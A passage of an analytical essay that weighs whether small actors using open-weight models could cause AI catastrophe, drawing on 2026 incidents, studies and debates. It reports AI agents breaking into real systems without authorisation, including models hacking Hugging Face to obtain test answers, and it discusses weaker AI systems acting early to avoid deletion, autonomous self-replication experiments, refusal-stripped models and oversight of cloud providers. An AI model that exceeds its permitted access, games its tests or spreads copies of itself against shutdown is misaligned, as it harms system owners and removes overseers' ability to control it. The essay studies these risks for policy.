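The imbalance partly reflects how much easier it is to observe the use of hosted models. Anthropic, for example, can build a database of malicious users because their requests pass through its servers, but nobody has such a record for a model on a private machine. De Gregorio adds that even when investigators find an attack, they can seldom trace it to a particular open-weight model. According to War on the Rocks (2026), open models also generally receive less scrutiny than those of the large laboratories.

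The size of this effect depends on two things nobody has measured well.

reported cases = actual cases × share noticed × share made public

Suppose, for illustration, that developers of closed models notice one in ten cases of misuse, and that other observers notice one in 200 cases involving open models. If they all publish every case they notice, equal amounts of misuse would produce 20 reports about closed models for every report about open ones.

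The Boko Haram interviews don't have this problem, because the researcher asked the users themselves, who named the major commercial systems. Closed models were more capable, needed no hardware and evidently helped enough. So the record probably reflects a real preference for closed models as well as a bias in observation. However, the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, and the preference could change quickly. If developers of closed models get better at banning terrorists, some of those users will presumably move to open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them.

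This record gives limited support to premise 3. It leaves little doubt that some small actors want to use AI for violence, but most of them used someone else's model without modifying it. They had no separate AI project for a regulator to detect, and the model's developer was in the best position to stop them.

### Counting models with their refusals removed

Modification has become common. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had stripped of refusals using one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said the work used to require a senior specialist but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. That can only be true of small models, but the largest ones aren't expensive to alter either. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism,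 said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that fine-tuning a model for harm would cost hundreds or at most a few thousand dollars.

Casper gave a higher count of 15,000 uncensored models, which anyone can find by searching Hugging Face for the right keywords. The two counts measure different things. In May, models altered by the popular method outnumbered those altered in other ways, so the total was probably below 12,000. Growth over the summer or a broader search may explain the difference between that and 15,000.

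Neither number is a good measure of how many dangerous projects exist. A single person can upload dozens of versions of one model in different sizes and file formats, and many of the models are old or weak. A listing also doesn't show that anyone used the model for harm. Schwartz mentioned legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and other people dislike refusals or want pornography. The counts can also understate the problem, because they leave out every altered model that someone kept private and treat a model with a million downloads the same as one with ten.

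The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within this limit what matters most is which requests the model will comply with. An altered model complies with nearly all of them, so the threat depends on how capable the model is and who has it, and one uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 may matter more than six thousand weak models.

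The growth in these models also shows that one person can matter without being dangerous. The creator of a free program that automatically removes refusals from models told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what people may ask. He seems to intend no harm, but his program lets people without technical skill do what previously took an expert, and he is working to keep it available even if hosting sites remove the altered models.

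### What GLM-5.3 could do for $1,000

A small actor with bad intentions could now do what Epoch AI did in its October 2026 study, which used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that once a person opened a web page, even without clicking on anything, an attacker could read files on their computer, including saved passwords. About 200 million people use Firefox.

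The attacks covered every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model needed no help after its first instruction. The Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours per release.

All six successes relied on the same previously unpublished flaw, so they are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox release of 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and make money from what he stole.

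The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash cost even less to use in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack from already public Chrome flaws in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

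Money is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of attack. But the researchers in both studies knew how to set up such a test, and neither study found criminals doing the same. For cybercrime, premise 3 needs little further argument, because many people already break into computers for profit and will use a cheaper method if it works.

### The 153-person biology trial

There is less reason to expect such a step in biology. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Both groups attempted a series of tasks related to producing a virus, one with access to AI models and the other with only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core tasks, which four of 77 people managed with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

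So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 7.5 percentage points either way, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate or made it much lower. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled these results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

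The participants used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since overtaken some of the best closed models of that time in general ability, so the trial comes close to testing what a small actor could have downloaded in 2026. It can't show what a novice could do with today's strongest models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a more worrying RAND study from December 2025, which found that the models of the time could successfully guide users through the technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give correct instructions that a beginner still fails to carry out. The trial is better evidence about beginners, who make up most of the people who might try, than about a trained biologist who gets stuck on one step.

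### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center published its pre-mortem on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. The report ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted terrorist attack might happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that an attack would count as major if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or caused over $1 billion in damage. He saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

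Casper's most relevant prediction is that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers can make a closed model very secure by combining refusals, filters and user monitoring, while an open-weight model has far fewer reliable defences. The prediction would be wrong only if the attackers used a well-protected closed model. After a successful attack, many people would say that the model's safeguards must have been poor, so it would help to agree beforehand on what counts as poor. The Government Accountability Office's results also suggest that the leading closed models may not be as well protected as he implies.

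Even a correct prediction might not support premise 3. Casper described three ways to misuse an open-weight model. An attacker could use it as released, modify it themselves, or download a version someone else had uncensored. In the first case nobody has modified the model, and in the third the attacker never ran a project that monitoring could have found. An attack with a poorly protected closed model would show a failure to supervise large companies, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument claims.

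Casper also thought an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open systems stay about six months behind. He expected a temporary disruption in cybersecurity to follow.

### The unauthorised agents of 2026

The largest developers account for most of the recorded cases of AI systems acting without authorisation. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, two OpenAI models broke in to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to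 find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. By October, the Harvard Gazette had reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia. OpenAI paused training its most advanced models and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable at staying within the limits OpenAI had set.

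In these incidents, the agents carried out real intrusions that nobody had ordered. The developers did not completely lose control, because they could still shut the agents down once they knew what was happening. No comparable record exists for small actors.

One explanation is that large developers run far more agents. OpenAI later built a test in which a model had to attack one service without touching several easy targets nearby. According to Clubic, GPT-5.6 Cyber left those targets alone in 94.49% of runs without a safety instruction, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%. At these rates, 10,000 runs would produce 551 violations with the older model and seven with the newer one. A startup that ran the older model 20 times would expect about one. OpenAI designed the test to provoke violations, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower, but the number of incidents would still grow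 with the number of runs. Large developers also have the most capable agents and often test them with some safeguards switched off.

The other explanation is that people watch large developers more closely. These developers keep detailed logs and sometimes let outsiders such as METR read them. A startup whose agent scanned a stranger's server might treat it as a bug, or might not even notice. Victims can still notice an intrusion, whoever is behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. But victims often can't identify the culprit, so some unexplained attacks could in principle come from small actors' runaway agents. A case on the scale of July's is unlikely to be among them, since few small actors could run hundreds of capable agents at once.

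For loss of control, the record of 2026 counts against the idea that small actors are the main danger, and poor observation explains only part of the difference. The record also supports the half of premise 3 about carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best-paid security staff in the industry, and they still set up tests that their agents escaped. Smaller companies have fewer people to check their tests. Downloadable models lag four to seven months behind in cyber ability, so many of these companies could soon be running models as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

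### Motive, ability and the number of attempts

The usual reassurance about deliberate mass harm is that few people want to cause it and very few of those could. The history of terrorism supports this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, but Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that they managed only crude weapons that killed few people. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* says that terrorists have generally preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

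Wider access could change this in several ways. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors.

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity

The paper examines how conflicts that don't involve the great powers might affect the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, partly by spreading AI capabilities. It says these conflicts would likely raise the success rate, but its conclusions about the other two factors are less certain.

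To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people in the world would kill on a large scale if they could, and one in 10,000 of them has the necessary skill. That makes one capable attacker. If a downloadable model raised that share to one in 1,000, there would be ten. The true number without the model may be lower than this calculation suggests, because people with the patience and stability to become experts rarely want to commit mass murder. A model that supplies the expertise weakens this protection, because its user no longer needs years of training.

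The preference for cheap and accessible tools doesn't clearly favour the sceptics either, because an open-weight model is both, and is easy to adapt. It is doubtful whether such a model is reliable enough, and the biology trial is fairly reassuring on that point. Most people who want to kill will probably go on choosing guns, vehicles and explosives, because these work. AI might also lead to more attempts that fail. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some models without refusals give cheerful encouragement to users who ask about building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on isolated people. An overconfident beginner is more likely to get caught or injure himself than to cause a catastrophe, but a few such people may get further than they would have alone.

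The lack of a mass-casualty attack so far is weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely. If an event hasn't happened during a period of observation, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about three divided by the length of that period. Boko Haram's members date their use of AI to 2023, so the period is roughly three years, and the rate could be as high as about one attack a year. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but for most of those three years nobody could download a model like GLM-5.3.

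## Whether a small actor's system could cause catastrophe in a world with stronger AI

The premise about harm is that a small actor's system could cause a catastrophe even where others have stronger AI. It is the hardest of the five premises to test. No such catastrophe has happened, so the debate is mostly about whether the small actor or those with stronger AI would win. People who take AI risk seriously also disagree more sharply about this premise than about the other four.

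### Loss of control as mainly a laboratory problem

Many AI safety researchers worry much more about losing control of a model inside a leading laboratory than of a downloaded one. They reason that as long as the best closed models stay ahead, their developers will encounter each dangerous ability first, and by the time a small actor has it, somebody else will have a stronger system. Supporters of this view differ on how the lead would protect people.

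In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend, he thinks they will have that time to warn people about dangerous open-weight models, prepare for them and work out a strategy. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that. But he also writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the strongest models are misaligned, their warnings would be of little use, and small actors would no longer be the main problem.

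Alexander adds that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. In 2016, he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. At the time he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had one could become a frontier laboratory. The cost of training has since made this less of a worry, but the worry would return if Steven Byrnes were right that a much cheaper kind of AI is possible.

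Daniel Kokotajlo relies more on the strength of the leading systems than on warnings from them. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* objects that such scenarios ignore open-weight models, and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. He thought a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, but by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. In his view, they would probably discover a terrorist group building a biological weapon. If the group succeeded anyway, they would know how to stop the weapon or limit the damage. He said twice that he wasn't confident about this.

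His argument depends on how fast AI improves, because the same lag in months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster.

ratio of abilities = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

On the Lyptus Research figures for hacking, the ratio is about two. If ability doubled every month, a six-month lag would mean a ratio of 64. Defenders with a 64-fold advantage might well find and stop most small projects, but a twofold advantage is easy to waste through poor organisation. Nobody knows whether progress will speed up that much, and task length is only a rough measure of power.

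The critic also thought that slowing down the leading laboratories could make open-weight models more dangerous. A slowdown might reduce the risk of losing control of the strongest systems, but it would also delay the superintelligent police that Kokotajlo's answer relies on. In the meantime, small actors might already have what they need for a biological attack. A slowdown is no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI paused training its most advanced models in 2026. But it would probably hold back open-weight models too, because their developers learn from closed ones. A slowdown would do the most harm if small actors already had a dangerous ability when it began and the defence still needed stronger AI.

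Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the more modest claim that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned their models or keep them under control, even while others run misaligned AI without safeguards. The aligned or controlled models can defend against attacks by the others and compete with them for resources and in research. Shlegeris could be right even if a catastrophe still happened in such a world, so his claim doesn't refute premise 4. It is still a good reason to work on safety at large laboratories.

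### The chips that a download doesn't include

Another argument for the laboratories' advantage is that anyone can copy a model's weights, but running millions of copies takes an enormous number of chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, although 18 are just enough to hold the compressed weights. The article also mentions a letter arguing that people will ordinarily use models of this size through specialised cloud companies. Those companies can verify customers, keep logs and limit use.

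Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how large the difference could be. Suppose 64 chips can run 500 copies of a model at once, and each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. A criminal group could rent 64 chips for about $92,000 a month. Running a million copies would take 128,000 chips and cost about $2.2 billion a year, far more than a small actor could afford. Frontier-scale monitoring would probably also detect a cluster that large. A company with a million chips could run nearly eight million copies.

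Extra chips can also make each copy more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that using more computing at inference can greatly change a model's risk without further training. The same weights are therefore more dangerous when a rich user runs them. Most measurements of the lag don't capture this because testers usually give every model a similar budget. In a real contest, the large developer could spend thousands of times more than its opponent.

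This argument is strong for activities that require a large workforce, such as attacking thousands of companies at once or doing AI research faster than a leading laboratory. It is much weaker when someone needs only advice. In AISI's network tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 50 cents per million tokens. Someone who wanted instructions for a weapon, and some help when an experiment failed, might need only a few million tokens, which would cost a couple of dollars at that price.

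*The Closing Window* (2026) also doubts that the need for chips would be much of a barrier. It says frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. If the weights of such a model became public, it might be effectively impossible to prevent people from using it. If the weights were shared with only a limited group, there would be some chance of stopping their spread, but it would be hard to verify that the group hadn't made further copies.

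### Why the lead might go unused

A six-month lead gives no warning if the laboratory keeps quiet. Laboratories have commercial reasons to do so, and in early 2025 even Anthropic had committed to publishing test summaries only for models it had deployed, not for those still in development. Disclosure since then has been somewhat better than this suggests, with both OpenAI and Anthropic publishing accounts of break-ins by their own agents. But a laboratory can also fail to warn anyone because it hasn't noticed the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had discovered its agents' probable role.

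People may also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and applied outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the eight properties received the strongest rating in either direction.

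The ratings also depended on how strict the reviewers were. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise whether it is being tested, as "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". If specialists can interpret the same experiments so differently, a laboratory that announced a warning sign might start a long argument instead of prompting a quick response. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so newer evidence may be clearer. But Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

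Even if everyone understood a warning, it would work only if every developer able to publish a comparable model held back, because a single company that published one would give everyone the ability. A government could order only its own developers to stop, and a treaty would probably take much longer than six months.

Many people who want protection from small actors would object to the kind of defence Kokotajlo describes. He expects superintelligent systems to catch terrorists partly because they would have access to the data of American intelligence agencies. To find everyone who misused a downloaded model, these systems might have to watch homes and businesses around the world, including in countries that had not agreed to it. In the same exchange, an *AI 2027* co-author thought that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading side would realistically launch first strikes against terrorist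 groups and rival companies that seemed a real threat.

A defender's AI might also have less freedom than an attacker's. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an aligned system acts on behalf of people or companies that must obey the law. For example, the law might not allow it to break into a stranger's server to switch off a hostile AI, which could itself ignore such limits. Governments could change the law or give the police special powers, and in an emergency they probably would, but a server abroad would still be hard to reach legally.

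Byrnes is pessimistic for similar reasons in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He doubts that well-behaved AGIs could reliably protect the world from ones that careless people had let loose, even if the well-behaved ones came first. Attacking is often easier than defending, and people might not trust their own AGIs enough to let them do what defence required. He also expects that AGI may need little computing power, which would put it within reach of many more people and make a large developer's chips a less decisive advantage. His worry is less pressing if AGI turns out to need a huge data centre.

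### How much six months of warning is worth

The value of the lead depends on how long a defence takes to put in place. If it takes longer than the lead, small actors have a dangerous ability with no defence in place for the difference between the two.

exposure = time to recognise the danger + time to devise a defence + time to deploy it − lag

Suppose it takes one month to recognise a danger, two to devise a defence and six to deploy it. The defence is in place after nine months, so a six-month lag leaves three months of exposure. The table compares this example with three others, using invented times in months.

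| Danger | Recognise | Devise | Deploy | Exposure with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General example | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Flaw in a browser that updates itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None, with 4 months to spare |
| Flaw in hospital or factory equipment | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 13.5 |
| New virus that requires a vaccine | 1 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

With AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber ability, the exposure in the general example would be two to five months. That range may not apply to biology.

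Six months is long enough to fix flaws in software that updates itself. A laboratory can use its strongest model to find flaws in widely used programs and report them to the maintainers before anyone can download a model that would find the same flaws. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, and this can make the effective lead longer than the measured one.

Equipment that nobody updates is much harder to protect. A hospital may keep a scanner for ten years and fear that new software will break it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test. So during the deployment period, defenders are making progress but can also be more vulnerable than before.

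For a new virus, the table may be too optimistic. Nobody can make a vaccine against a virus they know nothing about, and governments would be unlikely to vaccinate whole populations against one that might never exist. Work on a vaccine might therefore begin only when people fell ill. The lead would then save no time, unless the stronger AI made vaccine development and production much faster.

Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the virus. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and pay for early detection of outbreaks. They can start before anyone publishes a dangerous model, and most of the delay would then be political. These measures would shorten the exposure more than another month of lag would. They would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worthwhile even if premise 4 is false.

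The calculation also treats each danger separately, although new ones will keep appearing. If a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each led to three months of exposure, small actors would have an ability with no defence against it half of the time. With 18 months of exposure, they would have three such abilities at any time. A constant lag gives lasting protection only if defenders finish each defence before they have to start the next, or find defences that work against many dangers at once.

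### Harms that need scale and harms that need one success

The critic of *AI 2027* asked why a rogue AI with the abilities of a 2027 frontier model should be terrifying in 2027 and not even worth mentioning a year later. The answer depends on what the AI is doing. If it were trying to seize power, its strength relative to its opponents would matter most, and by then they would be much stronger. But if it were helping someone make a virus, the existence of stronger AI elsewhere would not by itself make the virus less deadly.

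Taking over governments, armies or large parts of the economy requires scale. An attacker would have to do many things well for a long time, while defenders could recover from a failure and learn from it. The laboratories' lead, their chips and their ability to run millions of copies of their models should therefore give them a large advantage over a small actor's system, and they would also have the police on their side.

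One successful attack is enough to cause a pandemic. If defenders had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt to release a pandemic virus, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts got through would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In a long struggle for power, stopping 99% of attacks would be close to total victory. Stronger AI could still help by preventing attempts or limiting the damage afterwards, but it would have to perform extremely well for a very long time.

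Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* develops the general form of this worry. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly good or mixed ones, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials, but they need rare materials that are hard to produce, so governments have been able to control them. Bostrom considers this luck, since physicists in the 1930s could not have known how difficult the weapons would be to make.

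Bostrom thought a cheap and highly destructive technology would be disastrous as long as states can't reliably prevent individuals from acting, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use the technology even if it greatly harmed them. Changing the first condition would require far more effective policing, and changing the second would require far stronger global government. He described an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledged that such a system could serve a tyrant.

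Open-weight models might matter in this argument by giving many people access to an existing black ball that currently takes rare expertise to use, even if the models aren't black balls themselves. Whether biology contains such a technology and whether a chatbot could supply the missing expertise are empirical questions. The trial in which novices did little better with AI than without it suggests that practical laboratory skill was still an obstacle with models from mid-2025. If it remains one, open-weight models can't create the danger Bostrom feared, even if they are widely distributed.

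The risk also depends heavily on how many people would try. Kokotajlo said he would become much more concerned if someone convinced him that, for example, ten groups would love to build a super-virus and lacked only the technical knowledge an AI could provide. At least one past group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, partly fits this description. Before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it tried and failed to carry out attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin, though neither of these causes a pandemic.

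Alexander is less worried about terrorism because he expects a small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, to come before a large one. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but respond strongly after the first small one. In his view, AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one. He thinks governments would then panic and ban everything. He also notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero.

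Alexander acknowledges that there may be no attack between the two stages, because such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose there is one attempt a year on average. If effectiveness doubled every four months, the nine doublings would take three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time would be about 5%. If it doubled every month, they would take nine months, and the chance of no attempt would be about 47%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and the higher frequency would lower both figures. He also thinks hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention.

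His argument works better for cybercrime than for biology. A wave of expensive break-ins would probably make governments act long before hackers could bring down civilisation. A failed biological attack might attract little attention, and investigators might not find out that the attacker had used AI. More importantly, a ban after the first attack would come too late if people had already downloaded a model good enough for a larger attack.

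For loss of control, a foreshock seems more likely than Alexander suggests. He expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a weaker system might act too early. Such a system might expect its developer to delete it, misjudge its chances or pursue a goal that falls short of world takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly suggests that a model facing replacement in a few months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Early attempts would mostly fail, and each would give defenders some warning.

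A small actor's system could still do serious damage. Uuk and colleagues describe a classification by Stix and others that sorts cases of loss of control by how severe the damage is and how hard it is to stop. A small company's runaway agent might destroy a lot of data before somebody switched it off, which would be severe but short. To cause lasting loss of control, the agent would have to survive everything that people with stronger AI did to shut it down, which would be much easier if it could spread.

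### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the most plausible way for a small system to gain scale. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent placing a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the weights and the software needed to run them. A system that could also obtain computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down might no longer need its original owner. It would run on other people's chips, so a small actor's limited budget would constrain it less.

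*The Closing Window* notes that such a system might spread widely and still be unable to do much harm. One that was both dangerous and able to spread could be extremely hard to shut down, because defenders would have to find every copy, whereas switching off an ordinary agent usually means dealing with one company.

Tests show rapid progress on the individual skills needed for self-replication. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The leading models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The institute tested these skills separately in a controlled environment, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could combine them in the real world. The institute had seen no evidence of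 models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed, both from 2025, disagreed. One found that models could copy themselves when they already had access to the target machine. The other tested a wider range of skills and found that models still fell short of what replication would require.

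*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports a newer experiment in which open-weight models broke into weakly protected test machines and installed working copies of themselves. Some of those copies then did the same to other machines. The best open-weight model, which has 27 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of such runs, compared with 6% for a version released nine months earlier. Opus 4.6 installed copies of an open-weight model because it had no access to its own weights.

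The experiment leaves out much of what makes replication hard. The target machines had no security software watching them, and each had a flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. The researchers also told the models to replicate and gave them the address of the first target. Few servers on the internet have chips that can run such a model, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

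Whether such a system would spread depends on the same arithmetic as an epidemic.

new copies per copy = suitable machines attacked before shutdown × success rate

If the result is below one, the system dies out. In the later stages of the experiment, one of the larger models succeeded 6% to 9% of the time. At that rate, each copy would have to attack at least 11 to 17 suitable machines before somebody stopped it for the system to survive. Real machines are better protected, which would raise the number, while more capable models would lower it. Air and colleagues note that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so a system that passed the threshold could grow quickly until it ran out of suitable machines.

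Even a successful system might remain small compared with a large laboratory. If it took over 1,000 servers with eight chips each, it would have 8,000 chips, less than 1% of what a company with a million chips has. It would also face a trade-off, because the models that fit on the most machines are less capable, while a more capable model such as Kimi K3 would need dozens of connected chips for each working copy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that an agent could instead rent access to models from commercial providers under a pseudonym. It would then not need to copy its own weights, but it would need money, and the providers could cut it off.

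A person could instruct an AI to replicate itself, so the risk doesn't depend on the AI having aims of its own. Air and colleagues think that criminals and state-aligned groups have good reasons to use self-replicating agents, and that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy them. Criminals already release programs that spread by themselves, and AI could let such a program find new weaknesses as it spreads. The most likely result in the near future is a computer worm that causes expensive damage until stronger defenders eventually remove it. To cause a lasting loss of control, the worm would have to keep infecting machines faster than those defenders could clean them, and no published experiment has tested a model against such active defenders.

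## How small projects could be detected, and what can be done once weights are public

A worm draws attention by attacking other people's machines. Most small projects would leave less obvious signs, and no single organisation would see every sign. A hosting site might know about an upload, a cloud company about a rental and a colleague about a conversation. The police would know nothing until one of them reported it.

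### Hosting sites and the ancestry of models

Hugging Face is the obvious place to look first. It hosted more than two million public models in 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Uncensored models are easy to find there, because people who remove a model's refusals often advertise it. Hugging Face can also see which account uploaded a file, how often people downloaded it, and which parent model the uploader named. It can then take the file down.

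The site has no record of a model that nobody uploads, and someone planning a crime has little reason to publish the model they plan to use. Labels also depend on the uploader's honesty.

Researchers are working on ways to establish a model's ancestry without relying on labels. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 review, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, mentions methods for studying a model's heritage and for watermarking its weights. It compares them to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both can be useful even though people can get around them with some effort. According to the review, the main obstacle is probably getting hosting sites to build such methods into their systems.

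If testers found that one base model was unusually easy to make dangerous, a hosting site could use these methods to find unlabelled models derived from it. Police who seized a computer after an attack could identify the public model the attacker had started from, which investigators can seldom do now. In both cases somebody already has the file, so tracing ancestry helps more to explain a project than to discover it.

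### Cloud companies

Anyone whose project is too large for a home computer must buy or rent chips. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, estimates that eight chips suitable for one of the strongest open-weight models would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Leaving out electricity, buying becomes cheaper after roughly seven months. Because no cloud company can observe what happens on purchased chips, a criminal group with a long project has a financial reason to choose the option that is harder to detect.

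Many people instead use an inference provider, a company that runs the model and charges for access. The provider handles every request, so it could screen them all. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent providers, and none described a mandatory filter on every prompt and answer. Where filters existed, customers could generally decide whether and how to use them. The companies may do more than they publish, but several offer the same models, so a person blocked by one can try another. Inference providers also often rent their chips from another company, which then knows the provider but not the people who use the model.

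Identity checks would help with part of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) discusses a proposal that American cloud companies verify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs to prevent money laundering. He points out that such checks suit large training runs, whose customers are easy to identify and commit to long jobs. Requests to run a model are small and numerous, and other programs often send them. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example, a little over two hours on one server, looks more like ordinary traffic than like a large training run. Even after verifying a customer's name, the cloud company wouldn't know what the job was for, but the check would discourage some people and give the police a lead after a crime.

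Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, which makes this kind of oversight more practical. But Ansari assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that ran the models itself, and Ansari treats models run on people's own hardware as a limit on the scope of his ratings.

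### Threat intelligence and whistleblowers

Investigators can also look for the effects of a project instead of the project itself. According to RUSI, Google reported in May 2026 that criminals were preparing a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that AI had helped develop the attack. Investigators could learn of the plan without knowing how much computing power or whose model the criminals had used.

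This works best for cybercrime, where attackers have to interact with other people's systems and many security companies are watching. A person working on a biological weapon might show no outward sign except some purchases, and the first incident report might come from a hospital treating victims.

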